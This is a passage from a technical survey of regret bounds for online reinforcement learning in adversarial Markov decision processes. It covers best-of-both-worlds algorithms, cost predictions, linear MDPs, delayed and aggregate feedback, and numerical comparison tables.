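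Zhang measures the transition errors by the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_{s'}\big(\sqrt{P(s'\mid s,a)}-\sqrt{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}\big)^2$. An estimate of a probability $p$ from $N$ visits is typically off by $\sqrt{p/N}$, so its square root is off by about $1/(2\sqrt N)$, whatever $p$ is. The squared distance is therefore of order $S_{h+1}/N$, while the total variation distance in the proof of UOB-REPS is of order $\sqrt{S_{h+1}/N}$. With 10 possible next states, the sum of $\sqrt{10/N}$ over a million visits is about 6,300 and grows as the square root of the number of visits. The sum of $10/N$ is about 140 and grows only logarithmically.

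The remaining regret comes from mirror descent. The bias makes its inputs larger and noisier than in UOB-REPS, so B²OMD adds a logarithmic barrier to control them. Mirror descent's regret rises from $\sqrt{HSAK}$ to $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which still matches the lower bound.

### The bounds in numbers

Most of these bounds also contain an additive term that grows at most logarithmically with K. Researchers usually leave out such terms when they compare algorithms, because the MDP stays the same while K grows, but the terms can be very large in problems of moderate size. The table assumes 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, so the largest possible total cost is $10^7$. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the whole bound, including the additive term, falls below the largest possible total cost over that many episodes. All figures leave out constants and logarithms.

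| | Feedback | Main term | Value | Additive term | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-REPS, known transitions | Bandit | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $7.1\times10^4$ | none | 50 |
| Li and Tsuchiya | Bandit | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $2.2\times10^5$ | $1.25\times10^{12}$ | $1.3\times10^{11}$ |
| Zhang | Bandit | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | $2.2\times10^5$ | $5\times10^{10}$ | $5\times10^9$ |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Full | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ | $7.1\times10^5$ | $5\times10^7$ | $5\times10^6$ |
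| Levy and colleagues | Bandit | $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAK}$ | $1.3\times10^6$ | none | $1.6\times10^4$ |
| UOB-REPS | Bandit | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | $2.2\times10^6$ | $5\times10^6$ | $7\times10^5$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Bandit | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ | $7.1\times10^6$ | $5\times10^8$ | $5.5\times10^7$ |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Full | $H^3\sqrt{SAK}$ | $2.2\times10^7$ | $5\times10^4$ | $5\times10^6$ |

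Li and Tsuchiya's additive term is of order $H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\}$ and comes from the transitions that the learner has not yet observed often enough to use. With the constants in their algorithm, the learner in this example must observe each transition more than $10^{13}$ times before using it. In a run of a million episodes, the learner would not observe any transition that often, so it would learn only from the costs of the first step. Zhang's additive term is of order $S^5A$, which is smaller here, but for the first five billion episodes it still exceeds the largest possible total cost.

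Among the algorithms for bandit feedback and unknown transitions, SN-PO therefore has the smallest complete bound in this example for any run of practical length. B²OMD's bound becomes smaller only after about $2\times10^{15}$ episodes.

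## Can the learner do better when the costs are not truly hostile?

The bounds so far hold for every sequence of cost functions, including sequences that no real process would produce. Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) argue in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization* that regret of order $\sqrt K$ is right for the worst case but often too pessimistic. In practice, costs may be drawn at random from one distribution, change slowly, or be roughly known in advance.

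If the learner knew the pattern in the costs, it could use an algorithm built for that pattern, but it usually doesn't. An algorithm built for random costs, such as one that always takes the action with the lowest average cost so far, is predictable and can have linear regret against an opponent. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms that keep a worst-case guarantee and also have much lower regret on easier cost sequences.

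### The gap between actions

Suppose each episode's cost function is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the lowest expected cost, and let $Q^*$ be its Q-function under the average costs. The gap of an action is the extra expected cost of taking it once and following $\pi^*$ afterwards:

$$\Delta(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\min_b Q^*(s,b).$$

By the performance-difference lemma, the regret against $\pi^*$ is each worse action's gap times the expected number of times the learner takes it, summed over all states and actions.

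If the costs in the two-day workshop average to those in the first table, running the worn machine on day 1 leads to an expected total cost of 1 and repairing it leads to 1.3, so repairing has a gap of 0.3. An owner who repairs it on day 1 in a tenth of episodes and otherwise acts optimally has an average regret of 0.03 per episode.

To tell two actions with gap $\Delta$ apart, the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ tries of the worse one, each adding $\Delta$ to the regret. It must also retry the action that looks worse from time to time, in case early results were misleading. The best possible regret is therefore of order $\log K/\Delta$. This is consistent with the lower bound of $H\sqrt{SAK}$ for unknown transitions, because its hard examples have gaps that shrink as $K$ grows.

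### The self-bounding argument

"Best-of-both-worlds" algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt K$ when an opponent chooses the costs and of order $\log K$, or a power of $\log K$, when the costs are random. The learner does not need to know which case applies. *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (Jin and Luo, 2020) explains the main argument for a single state with bandit feedback.

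The learner uses follow-the-regularised-leader with a learning rate of $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, and replaces the negative entropy with $-\sum_a\sqrt{q(a)}$, a version of the "Tsallis entropy". For any action $a^*$, its regret satisfies

$$R_K\le B\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{a\ne a^*}\sqrt{\frac{q_k(a)}{k}}\Big],$$

where $q_k(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and B is a constant. Against an opponent, the sum of $\sqrt{q_k(a)}$ over the actions is at most $\sqrt A$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt k$ is at most $2\sqrt K$. The regret is then at most $2B\sqrt{AK}$.

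If the costs are random, let $a^*$ be the best action. Since $\sqrt{xy}\le(x+y)/2$,

$$B\sqrt{\frac{q_k(a)}{k}}\le\frac12q_k(a)\Delta(a)+\frac{B^2}{2k\Delta(a)}.$$

Summed over all episodes and worse actions, the first term on the right is exactly half the regret. Moving it to the left-hand side gives

$$R_K\le B^2(1+\ln K)\sum_{a\ne a^*}\frac1{\Delta(a)}.$$

The argument is called "self-bounding" because the regret appears on both sides of the inequality. If the learner often chose a worse action, its true regret would exceed the first bound, so it must choose that action less and less often.

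With two actions, $B=1$, a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, the bound for random costs is about 148, while the worst-case bound is about 2,800. If the gap is below about 0.005, the worst-case bound is smaller. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so the learner doesn't need to know the gap.

The argument also covers random costs that an opponent has partly altered. If the alterations have total size $C$ and the bound without them is $U$, the regret is of order $U+\sqrt{UC}$. In the example, alterations with a total size of 1,000 add a term of about 385. This result requires that the opponent alter only the costs. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that sublinear regret is impossible in general if the opponent also fully controls the transitions.

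### From one state to many

For an MDP, the proof needs a similar bound that leaves out the best action in every state. With the Tsallis entropy over occupancy measures, Jin and Luo could leave out only one state-action pair per layer. In the five-day week, the machine may be good or worn on Tuesday, so the best policy uses two pairs in that layer. One of them stays in the sum, and because its visit probability is constant, its terms again add up to order $\sqrt K$.

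One solution for known transitions adds a second term, $-\sqrt{q(s)-q(s,a)}$, to the regulariser for every state-action pair. In effect, each state becomes a bandit problem whose probabilities add up to $q(s)$ instead of 1. The resulting algorithm always has regret of order at most $\sqrt{HSAK}$, like O-REPS, and of order $\log K$ when costs are random.

Jin, Huang and Luo (2021) showed in *The best of both worlds* that the extra term is unnecessary. Their proof replaces each estimated cost $\hat c_k(s,a)$ with $\hat Q_k(s,a)-\hat V_k(s)$, which is how much worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. This lowers the total cost of every policy by the same amount, $\hat V_k(s_1)$, so the learner's choices don't change, but the new costs are less noisy, which changes the analysis.

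Suppose a learner with a single state takes its favourite action with probability 0.99 and observes a cost of 0.8. The ordinary estimate is about 0.81 for that action and 0 for the others. The shift changes these to about 0.008 and −0.8. The large value now belongs to actions the learner rarely takes, so the noise shrinks as the learner settles on one action.

The same paper extends the result to unknown transitions, where errors in the estimated transitions usually add regret of order $\sqrt K$, even when costs are random. The shift works only for one fixed transition law, so the learner plans with its estimated law, subtracts a bonus from the costs of uncertain pairs, and restarts when some pair's visit count has doubled.

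Jin and colleagues keep a term that earlier proofs discarded, the amount by which the bonuses make the best policy's cost look lower than it is. Where the learner acts like the best policy, this term cancels most of the transition error. The remaining error comes mainly from episodes in which the learner departs from the best policy, and the self-bounding argument applies to those. With bandit feedback and random costs, the regret is of order $\log^2K$.

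Dann and colleagues achieved both guarantees with policy optimisation, which does not require solving a convex problem in every episode. They use the dilated bonuses of Luo and colleagues but leave out the transition error, so the bonuses contain only the regret of the bandit algorithms in the individual states. That regret shrinks as the algorithms settle on the best actions.

The table shows the bounds for 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, bandit feedback and a gap of 0.1 for every worse action. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the bound for random costs is smaller than the same algorithm's worst-case bound. All figures leave out constants, logarithms and lower-order terms.

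| | Transitions | Any costs | Random costs | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Luo | Known | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $4\times10^8$ | $3\times10^{13}$ |
| Jin and colleagues | Known | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | $4\times10^7$ | $3\times10^{11}$ |
| Dann and colleagues | Known | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | $4\times10^5$ | $3\times10^5$ |
| Jin and colleagues | Unknown | $(H+\sqrt A)S\sqrt{AK}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ | $4\times10^{16}$ |
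| Dann and colleagues | Unknown | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $5\times10^9$ | $5\times10^{10}$ |

When the transitions are unknown, the logarithmic bounds matter only in extremely long runs, although the algorithms may do better than their bounds. The bounds also require a single best action in every state, because a tie makes a gap zero and $1/\Delta$ infinite.

In *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) give a general method for converting worst-case algorithms into best-of-both-worlds ones, and apply it to MDPs. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) prove regret rates of $\log K$ and $\sqrt K$ for a learner that knows the transitions but sees only the total cost of each episode.

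### Predicting the costs

Costs that aren't random may still be predictable. A drone operator might have a wind forecast, for instance. Moon and Hashemi (2024), in *Optimistic Regret Bounds for Online Learning in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, give the learner a prediction $M_k$ of the cost function before each episode. Their algorithm extends O-REPS by including the prediction when it chooses the next occupancy measure. With bandit feedback, it also uses the prediction to estimate the costs:

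$$\hat c_k(s,a)=M_k(s,a)+\begin{cases}\dfrac{c_k(s,a)-M_k(s,a)}{q_k(s,a)+\gamma}&\text{if the learner visited }(s,a),\\[2mm]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a state-action pair has cost 0.8 and predicted cost 0.7, and the learner visits the pair with probability 0.05. With $\gamma=0$, ordinary importance weighting gives 16 after a visit and 0 otherwise. The new estimate is 2.7 after a visit and 0.7 otherwise. Both estimates average 0.8, but the standard deviation falls from about 3.5 to 0.44.

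For full information, let $e_k$ be the largest prediction error in episode $k$. Moon and Hashemi state a regret bound of order $\sqrt{H\sum_ke_k^2}$, up to logarithms. This cannot be right, because with useless predictions it would give $\sqrt{HK}$, which is below the lower bound of order $H\sqrt K$. The proof appears to treat the entries of an occupancy measure as if they summed to 1, but they sum to $H$. Correcting this gives $H\sqrt{\sum_ke_k^2}$, which matches the O-REPS bound when the predictions are useless and is far smaller when they are good.

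With bandit feedback, the bound grows with the total prediction error to the power 2/3, so the worst case is $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. The predictions must also never exceed the true costs, because the constant $\gamma$ pulls the average estimate towards the prediction, and a prediction that is too high could discourage the learner from trying a good action. If the transitions are unknown, a term of order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ remains even when the predictions are perfect.

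In one experiment, the learner controlled a simulated drone crossing a grid. Cells with turbulence cost 1, other moves cost a small amount, and the turbulence moved to a neighbouring cell every 1,000 episodes. The learner predicted that each state-action pair would cost what it had cost on the last visit, and reset its predictions to zero whenever the turbulence moved. This gave lower regret than a version of O-REPS without predictions. Resetting every 500 or 2,000 episodes hardly changed the result, although the longer interval sometimes made the predictions too high. The experiment covers only one small task, but it suggests that the condition on the predictions is stricter than necessary.

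### Bounds that depend on the actual costs

The learner can also make predictions from the costs it has seen. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, start every prediction at 1/2 and, after each visit to a pair, move its prediction a quarter of the way towards the observed cost. With known transitions and bandit feedback, their regret is of order

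$$\sqrt{SA\,\min\{L^*,\ HK-L^*,\ Q,\ V\}}+HSA,$$

up to logarithms. The quantities measure how easy the cost sequence is:

- $L^*$ is the total cost of the best fixed policy.
- $Q$ measures how far the costs stray from a single fixed cost function. In each episode and layer, it takes the largest difference and squares it.
- $V$ is the "path length" of the costs, the sum of all changes in the cost of every pair from one episode to the next.

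Since $L^*$ is at most $HK$, the bound is never of higher order than that of O-REPS, apart from the additive term. For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, $\sqrt{HSAK}$ is about 71,000. If the best policy has a cost of only 0.1 per episode, the first term falls to about 7,100. If the costs of ten pairs change by 0.5 every 1,000 episodes, $V$ is about 5,000 and the first term is about 1,600, which is smaller than the additive term of 5,000.

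The learner doesn't need to know any of these quantities, and its predictions can be too high or too low. The same algorithm has regret of order $\log K$ when costs are random. Predicting the average of all past costs instead gives a better logarithmic bound when the costs vary little, but loses the guarantee in terms of $V$.

Li and colleagues show that the dependence on $L^*$ and $Q$ is the best possible up to logarithms by taking a hard problem, running it for a fraction of the episodes and setting all later costs to zero. For $V$, the same method gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{HV}$, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{SA/H}$, about 7 in the example.

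In June 2026, Li and colleagues extended these guarantees to policy optimisation with unknown transitions. With bandit feedback, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{H^3S^2A\,\min\{L^*,\ HK-L^*,\ Q,\ V\}}+\sqrt{S^2A\,Q_{\text{trans}}},$$

leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms. For a visit to a state-action pair, consider the variance of the future cost across the possible next states. $Q_{\text{trans}}$ is the expected sum of these variances over all the learner's visits. In the two-day workshop, a repair on day 1 leads to a future cost of 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so it contributes 0.06. Running the worn machine contributes nothing, because the machine always stays worn.

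A term like this is unavoidable, because the lower bound of $H\sqrt{SAK}$ holds even when the cost function never changes, in which case $Q$ and $V$ are zero. But the term becomes small when the best policy has a low total cost, because $Q_{\text{trans}}$ is at most $H$ times the learner's total cost.

### Smooth control costs

In one class of problems, regret grows only as a power of $\log T$ even though an opponent chooses part of the costs. A "linearly solvable" MDP has a default transition law P, like a current that carries a boat. In each state the learner chooses its own distribution $G(\cdot\mid s)$ over the next states that P allows, and pays

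$$c_t(s)+D\big(G(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The opponent chooses the state cost $c_t$. The relative entropy D is a control cost that grows as the learner steers further from the default. O-REPS uses relative entropy only as a penalty to slow its own changes, whereas here it counts towards the total cost of both the learner and the best fixed policy.

In *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Neu and Gómez (2017) study this problem in a process that never restarts, with full information and a known default transition law that mixes. They prove regret of order $\log^2 T$, improving on the best earlier bound of order $T^{3/4}$. Their algorithm, "follow the leader", uses at each step the policy that would be optimal for the average of all past state costs.

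Follow the leader fails badly in the experts problem. Suppose action B costs 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while action G costs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second step, the action with the lower total so far always costs 1, so the learner's total cost over T steps is about T, while either action alone would have cost about T/2.

With control costs, the leader changes only slightly from step to step. For a fixed cost function, the optimal policy is

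$$G(s'\mid s)\ \propto\ P(s'\mid s)\,e^{-v(s')},$$

where $v(s')$ is the value of the next state. The numbers $e^{-v(s)}$ solve a system of linear equations, which gives the class its name. If the default law goes to B or G with equal chances from any state, the optimal probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\bar c}$, where $\bar c$ is a state's average cost. After 100 steps of the sequence above, the averages differ by only 0.005, so the learner still goes to each state with probability of about 1/2.

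The proof follows the same steps in general. One more cost function changes the average by at most $1/t$, so the next-state probabilities change by at most $\tau/t$ in total, where $\tau$ is the mixing time. The learner is always one step behind the best policy so far, and with changes this small, that adds regret of order $\tau^2\log T$. The actual distribution over states also lags behind the long-run distribution of the current policy, by order $\tau^3\log t/t$ at step $t$. These lags add up to order $\tau^3\log^2T$.

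The coin-toss argument shows that regret of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable in the experts problem, but it does not give that bound here because of the control costs. After $T$ tosses, the average costs of two states typically differ by about $1/\sqrt T$. Without control costs, a policy that always chose the state with the lower average cost would save about $1/\sqrt T$ per step, or $\sqrt T$ in total. With control costs, the best policy shifts its probabilities by only about $1/\sqrt T$, which saves about $1/T$ per step and a constant amount overall.

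With a mixing time of 5, the explicit regret bound is about 96,000 for a million steps and about 164,000 for 100 million. Neu and Gómez are almost certain that a more sophisticated algorithm could achieve regret of order $\log T$.

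## What if there are too many states to list, or costs arrive late or only as a total?

The $H\sqrt{SAK}$ bound of Li and Tsuchiya is below the largest possible total cost, $HK$, only when there are more episodes than state-action pairs. If the state is a picture of 20 by 20 black or white pixels, there are about $10^{120}$ states. A better algorithm would not help, because the lower bound has the same form. Unless the pairs are related in some way, visiting one gives the learner no information about the others.

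### Costs and transitions that are linear in known features

The most common way to link them is the linear MDP. Each state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, and for every pair in layer $h$

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\psi(s')\rangle,\qquad c_k(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{k,h}\rangle.$$

The learner doesn't know $\psi$, which stays fixed, or the vectors $\theta_{k,h}$, which the opponent chooses. The number of states may be infinite. The ordinary problem is the special case with $d=SA$, where each state-action pair's feature vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere.

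If the entries of every feature vector are shares that add up to 1, each action is a mixture of $d$ basic actions. For example, if $d=3$ and the basic actions cost 0, 0.5 and 1 in this episode, a state-action pair with shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 costs 0.2. The costs of the three basic actions determine the cost of every pair in the layer, including those the learner has never visited.

The Q-function of every policy is also linear in the features, because the expected future cost is a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(s,a)$. The learner therefore has to estimate only a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers per layer. Let $\phi_h$ be the feature vector it meets in layer $h$ and $L_h$ the cost from there to the end of the episode. Since $L_h$ equals $\langle\phi_h,w\rangle$ on average,

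$$\mathbb E[\phi_hL_h]=\Sigma\,w,\qquad\Sigma=\mathbb E[\phi_h\phi_h^\top],$$

so $\Sigma^{-1}\phi_hL_h$ is right on average. This is importance weighting with a matrix in place of a visit probability. The matrix $\Sigma$ depends on the unknown transitions, and the difficulty with bandit feedback is to estimate its inverse while the policy keeps changing.

### From $K^{14/15}$ to $\sqrt K$

Luo and colleagues gave the first sublinear regret bound for this setting in 2021, of order $K^{14/15}$. In 2023, Dai, Luo and colleagues reduced it to $K^{8/9}$, and Sherman, Koren and Mansour reduced it to $K^{6/7}$. *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gave two algorithms, a polynomial-time one with regret of order $K^{3/4}$ and a far slower one with regret of order $\sqrt K$.

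The polynomial-time algorithm keeps each policy for about $\sqrt K$ episodes to estimate $\Sigma$, so it makes only about $\sqrt K$ updates, each based on costs of order $\sqrt K$. Ignoring other factors, exponential weights then has regret of order $\sqrt{\sqrt K}\cdot\sqrt K=K^{3/4}$.

The other algorithm represents each policy $\pi$ by a vector $\phi^\pi$ with $dH$ entries, the expected features at each of the $H$ steps. The policy's expected cost in episode $k$ is $\langle\phi^\pi,\theta_k\rangle$, where $\theta_k$ joins that episode's $H$ cost vectors into one. This makes the problem bandit linear optimisation, as in MarcoPolo, except that the learner must estimate the vectors $\phi^\pi$ as it goes. The algorithm keeps a weight for every policy on a list, which has at least $10^{600}$ policies when $d=H=10$ and there are a million episodes. As when every policy is an expert, the list's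 length hardly affects the regret but makes the computation impossible.

Two papers from autumn 2026 achieved $\sqrt K$ regret in polynomial time, one by Liu, Wei and Zhou (*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*) and one by Kulkarni and colleagues. The table gives the bounds and the number of episodes after which each falls below the largest possible total cost when $d=H=10$ and $A=5$. It omits constants and logarithms.

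| | Regret | Polynomial time | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | $d^2H^4K^{14/15}$ | yes | $10^{75}$ |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | $d^{3/2}H^3K^{3/4}$ | yes | $10^{14}$ |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | $d^{7/2}H^{7/2}\sqrt K$ | no | $10^{12}$ |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | $d^5H^{9/2}\sqrt K$ | yes | $10^{17}$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $d^3H^4\sqrt K$ | yes | $10^{12}$ |
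| Lower bound | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | | $10^3$ |

The optimal rate in $K$ is now known, but the optimal dependence on $d$ and $H$ is not. In this example, the smallest upper bound for a polynomial-time algorithm is about 32,000 times the lower bound.

### Searching a set the learner does not know

Liu, Wei and Zhou keep the idea of representing policies by vectors but avoid the list. The vectors $\phi^\pi$ of all policies form a convex set $\mathcal K$, which the learner doesn't know. It maintains a larger set $\mathcal O$ that contains $\mathcal K$ with high probability, and runs exponential weights over all the points of $\mathcal O$. In each episode it does the following:

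1. It computes the mean and covariance of the current distribution over $\mathcal O$ and picks $2dH$ target points placed symmetrically around the mean.
2. For each target, it looks for a mixture of policies whose average vector is close to the target. If its data show that the target lies outside $\mathcal K$, it cuts off the part of $\mathcal O$ that contains the target and returns to step 1.
3. Once every target has a mixture, it picks a target at random, plays a random policy from that mixture, and estimates $\theta_k$ from the total cost of the episode.

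Step 2, an "approximate separation oracle", builds the mixture one policy at a time. At each stage it uses past transitions to plan the policy whose vector lies furthest in the direction from the current average to the target, then adds that policy to the mixture.

Suppose there are only two deterministic policies, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the target (0.5, 0.5), the procedure adds one policy and then the other, and their average is exactly the target. The target (0.8, 0.8) is impossible, because the entries of every mixture add up to 1. If the planner's margin of error is 0.1, the procedure rules this target out with a cut that keeps only points whose entries add up to at most 1.14. If the margin is larger than 0.42, the distance from the target to the line of possible mixtures, the procedure can't rule the target out. It then returns a mixture with a bound on the error, and playing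 that mixture provides data that reduce the error later.

The learner subtracts a bonus from its cost estimates to cover these errors. The squared errors add up to at most order $d^6H^5$ over the whole run, apart from logarithms, so the errors add up to at most order $d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt K$. They enter the regret with a factor of $d^2H^2$, which gives the final bound on the expected regret. The running time is polynomial in $K$, $d$, $H$ and $A$, but still long. Each mixture contains $K$ policies, so with $d=H=10$ and a million episodes the learner must plan at least 200 million policies per episode.

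### Estimating an inverse matrix from later episodes

Kulkarni and colleagues use policy optimisation and extend their method for listed states, which evaluates each policy on later episodes through rejection sampling. For a matrix $\Sigma$ with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, excluding 0,

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\tfrac12\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\Big(I-\tfrac12\Sigma\Big)^n.$$

For example, if $\Sigma$ is the number 0.2, the sum is $\frac12(1+0.9+0.81+\dots)=5$. As before, the learner accepts each later episode with probability 1/2 on average. An accepted episode with feature vector $\phi$ contributes the factor $I-\phi\phi^\top$, and a rejected one contributes $I$. The average factor is $I-\frac12\Sigma$, and multiplying the factors of successive episodes gives the powers in the sum. The policy can change in every episode.

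The sum must be cut off after finitely many terms, but if the features rarely point in some direction, $\Sigma$ has a very small eigenvalue and the sum needs a very large number of terms. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore sort the features of the last $\sqrt K$ episodes into regions, so that no direction is rare within a region, and run a separate estimate in each. There are only on the order of $\log K$ regions. A large exploration bonus covers the remaining features, a share of order $d^3/\sqrt K$.

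Each estimate for a region that holds a share $p$ of the features takes about $d/p$ episodes, ignoring logarithms. With $d=10$ and $p=0.02$, that is 500 episodes. The learner starts such an estimate in only one episode out of 50, so about 10 are running at any time. This keeps each policy change small, which the rejection sampling requires.

The guarantee holds with high probability, not only in expectation. Maintaining each running estimate takes order $d^2$ operations per episode, and the policy update has an explicit formula, so the method avoids the repeated planning that the separation oracle requires.

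### When the features are unknown

In a low-rank MDP, the transitions have the same linear form, but the learner doesn't know the features, only a class of candidates that contains them. *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for full information that explores for $n$ episodes to estimate the transitions, then runs policy optimisation on the estimate. The estimation error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ per episode, so the regret is of order $n+K/\sqrt n$, which is smallest at $n=K^{2/3}$. The regret is then of order $K^{2/3}$, compared with $K^{5/6}$ for an earlier algorithm that estimated the transitions and optimised the policy at the same time.

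With bandit feedback, they achieve $K^{2/3}$ regret with an algorithm that is too slow to run, and $K^{4/5}$ with one that is efficient if the learner can solve certain optimisation problems over the class of features. Both algorithms need costs that are linear in the features. They prove that without this assumption, regret of order $\sqrt{SAK}$ is unavoidable for long enough runs.

For example, suppose every action leads to one of S states with equal probability, and the opponent sets the costs in each state separately. A single feature then describes the transitions. With bandit feedback, the learner again faces S separate bandit problems, with total regret of order $\sqrt{SAK}$. With full information, the learner sees the costs in all states after every episode, so each state's expert algorithm learns from all K episodes, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{K\log A}$.

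The same thing happens in "linear mixture" MDPs, where the transition law is a weighted sum of $d$ known laws with unknown weights and the costs can be arbitrary. With full information, the best regret is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K$. With bandit feedback, the best bound that Kulkarni and colleagues list is $d\sqrt{HS^3K}+\sqrt{HSAK}$, which still grows with the number of states $S$.

### Linear control

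Control engineers study a version of the problem with infinitely many states. The state $x_t$ is a vector, such as a drone's position and speed, the action $u_t$ is another vector, and $x_{t+1}=Mx_t+Nu_t$ plus a disturbance, for fixed matrices $M$ and $N$. In *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (2018), Cohen, Hassidim and colleagues let an opponent choose a quadratic cost at each step. They assumed known matrices, random disturbances and full information, and proved regret of order $\sqrt T$ against linear policies that stabilise the system. The expected cost is linear in the long-run covariance of state and action, so they optimise over covariances much as O-REPS optimises over occupancy measures. In *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019), Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues let the opponent choose the disturbances as well, and allowed any convex cost. Their learner chooses actions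 as a linear function of past disturbances, which makes the cost convex in the function's coefficients, and its regret is again of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms.

### Costs that arrive late

Suppose the learner sees its path immediately but learns the costs of episode $k$ only $\delta_k$ episodes later. The opponent fixes the delays in advance, and $\mathcal D$ is their sum. Exponential weights changes its probabilities by an amount proportional to $\eta$ in each episode, so if the last $\delta_k$ updates are missing, the probabilities are off by about $\eta\delta_k$. Ignoring other factors, the regret is of order $1/\eta+\eta(K+\mathcal D)$, which the best $\eta$ reduces to order $\sqrt K+\sqrt{\mathcal D}$.

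A few very long delays could still increase regret, so Kulkarni and colleagues discard the costs of any episode whose delay exceeds a cap of about $\sqrt{\mathcal D}/H$. With a million episodes, H = 10 and every delay equal to 100, the cap is 1,000, and the learner uses the costs of all but the last 100 episodes, whose costs never arrive. If the opponent distributes the same total delay differently, the cap excludes at most about 100,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm already treats its own estimates as feedback that arrives late, so to handle delayed costs it only has to start each estimate later.

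| | Listed states | Linear MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}+H^3\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ | $d^3H^4\sqrt K+d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ |
| Lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}+H\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt K+H\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ |

With 100 states, 5 actions and a delay of 100 in every episode, the delay term in the lower bound is 100,000, less than half of the other term. The new upper bound does not yet guarantee anything at this size, because $H^3\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ alone equals the largest possible total cost. An earlier bound, proved by Zierahn and colleagues in 2025, is smaller in this example. It is $HS\sqrt{AK}+H\sqrt{\mathcal D}$ plus a term proportional to the longest delay.

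### Costs revealed only as a total

A patient may have a long course of treatment with only one measured outcome. Under aggregate feedback, the learner sees its path but only the total cost of the episode. In the five-day workshop, it sees one cost a week, compared with five under bandit feedback. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2021) gave the first algorithm for this feedback when an opponent chooses the costs. Its regret is of order $\sqrt K$, but with very large factors of S and A.

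*Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) gives a much simpler method, which replaces the Q-function with a "U-function". $U^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected cost of the whole episode, given that the learner visits $s$ and takes action $a$ there. U exceeds Q by the expected cost before reaching $s$. This cost does not depend on the action taken in $s$, so it cancels in the performance-difference lemma, and the learner can run policy optimisation on U. The learner estimates U by dividing the episode's total cost by the probability of visiting the pair $(s,a)$.

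In the two-day workshop with the costs in the first table and an owner who chooses at random, the expected cost of day 1 is 0.69, given that the machine is worn on day 2. On day 2, running the worn machine has a Q-value of 0.5 and repairing it has a Q-value of 1. Adding 0.69 to each gives U-values of 1.19 and 1.69, so the difference between the two actions is still 0.5.

With known transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour prove a regret bound of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}+H^3\sqrt K$ and a lower bound that matches the first term. Ito and colleagues remove the second term by running follow-the-regularised-leader over occupancy measures. The best regret is therefore larger than under bandit feedback by a factor of H. This is roughly because the costs of the other steps act as noise when the learner judges a single action, and their sum can be as large as H times the cost of one step.

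With unknown transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour's bound is of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, the same as for dilated bonuses with ordinary bandit feedback. For 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, the bound falls below the largest possible total cost after about 5 million episodes, whereas the 2021 algorithm's bound does so only after about $3\times10^{23}$. These bounds leave open whether the factor of S can be reduced to $\sqrt S$, as it was in 2026 for ordinary bandit feedback.

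Linear MDPs also allow aggregate feedback. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) covers costs drawn from a fixed distribution. The algorithm of Liu, Wei and Zhou extends this to costs that an opponent chooses. It doesn't need the costs of individual steps, because an episode's expected total cost is linear in the policy's vector $\phi^\pi$.

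## What if the opponent also controls the transitions?

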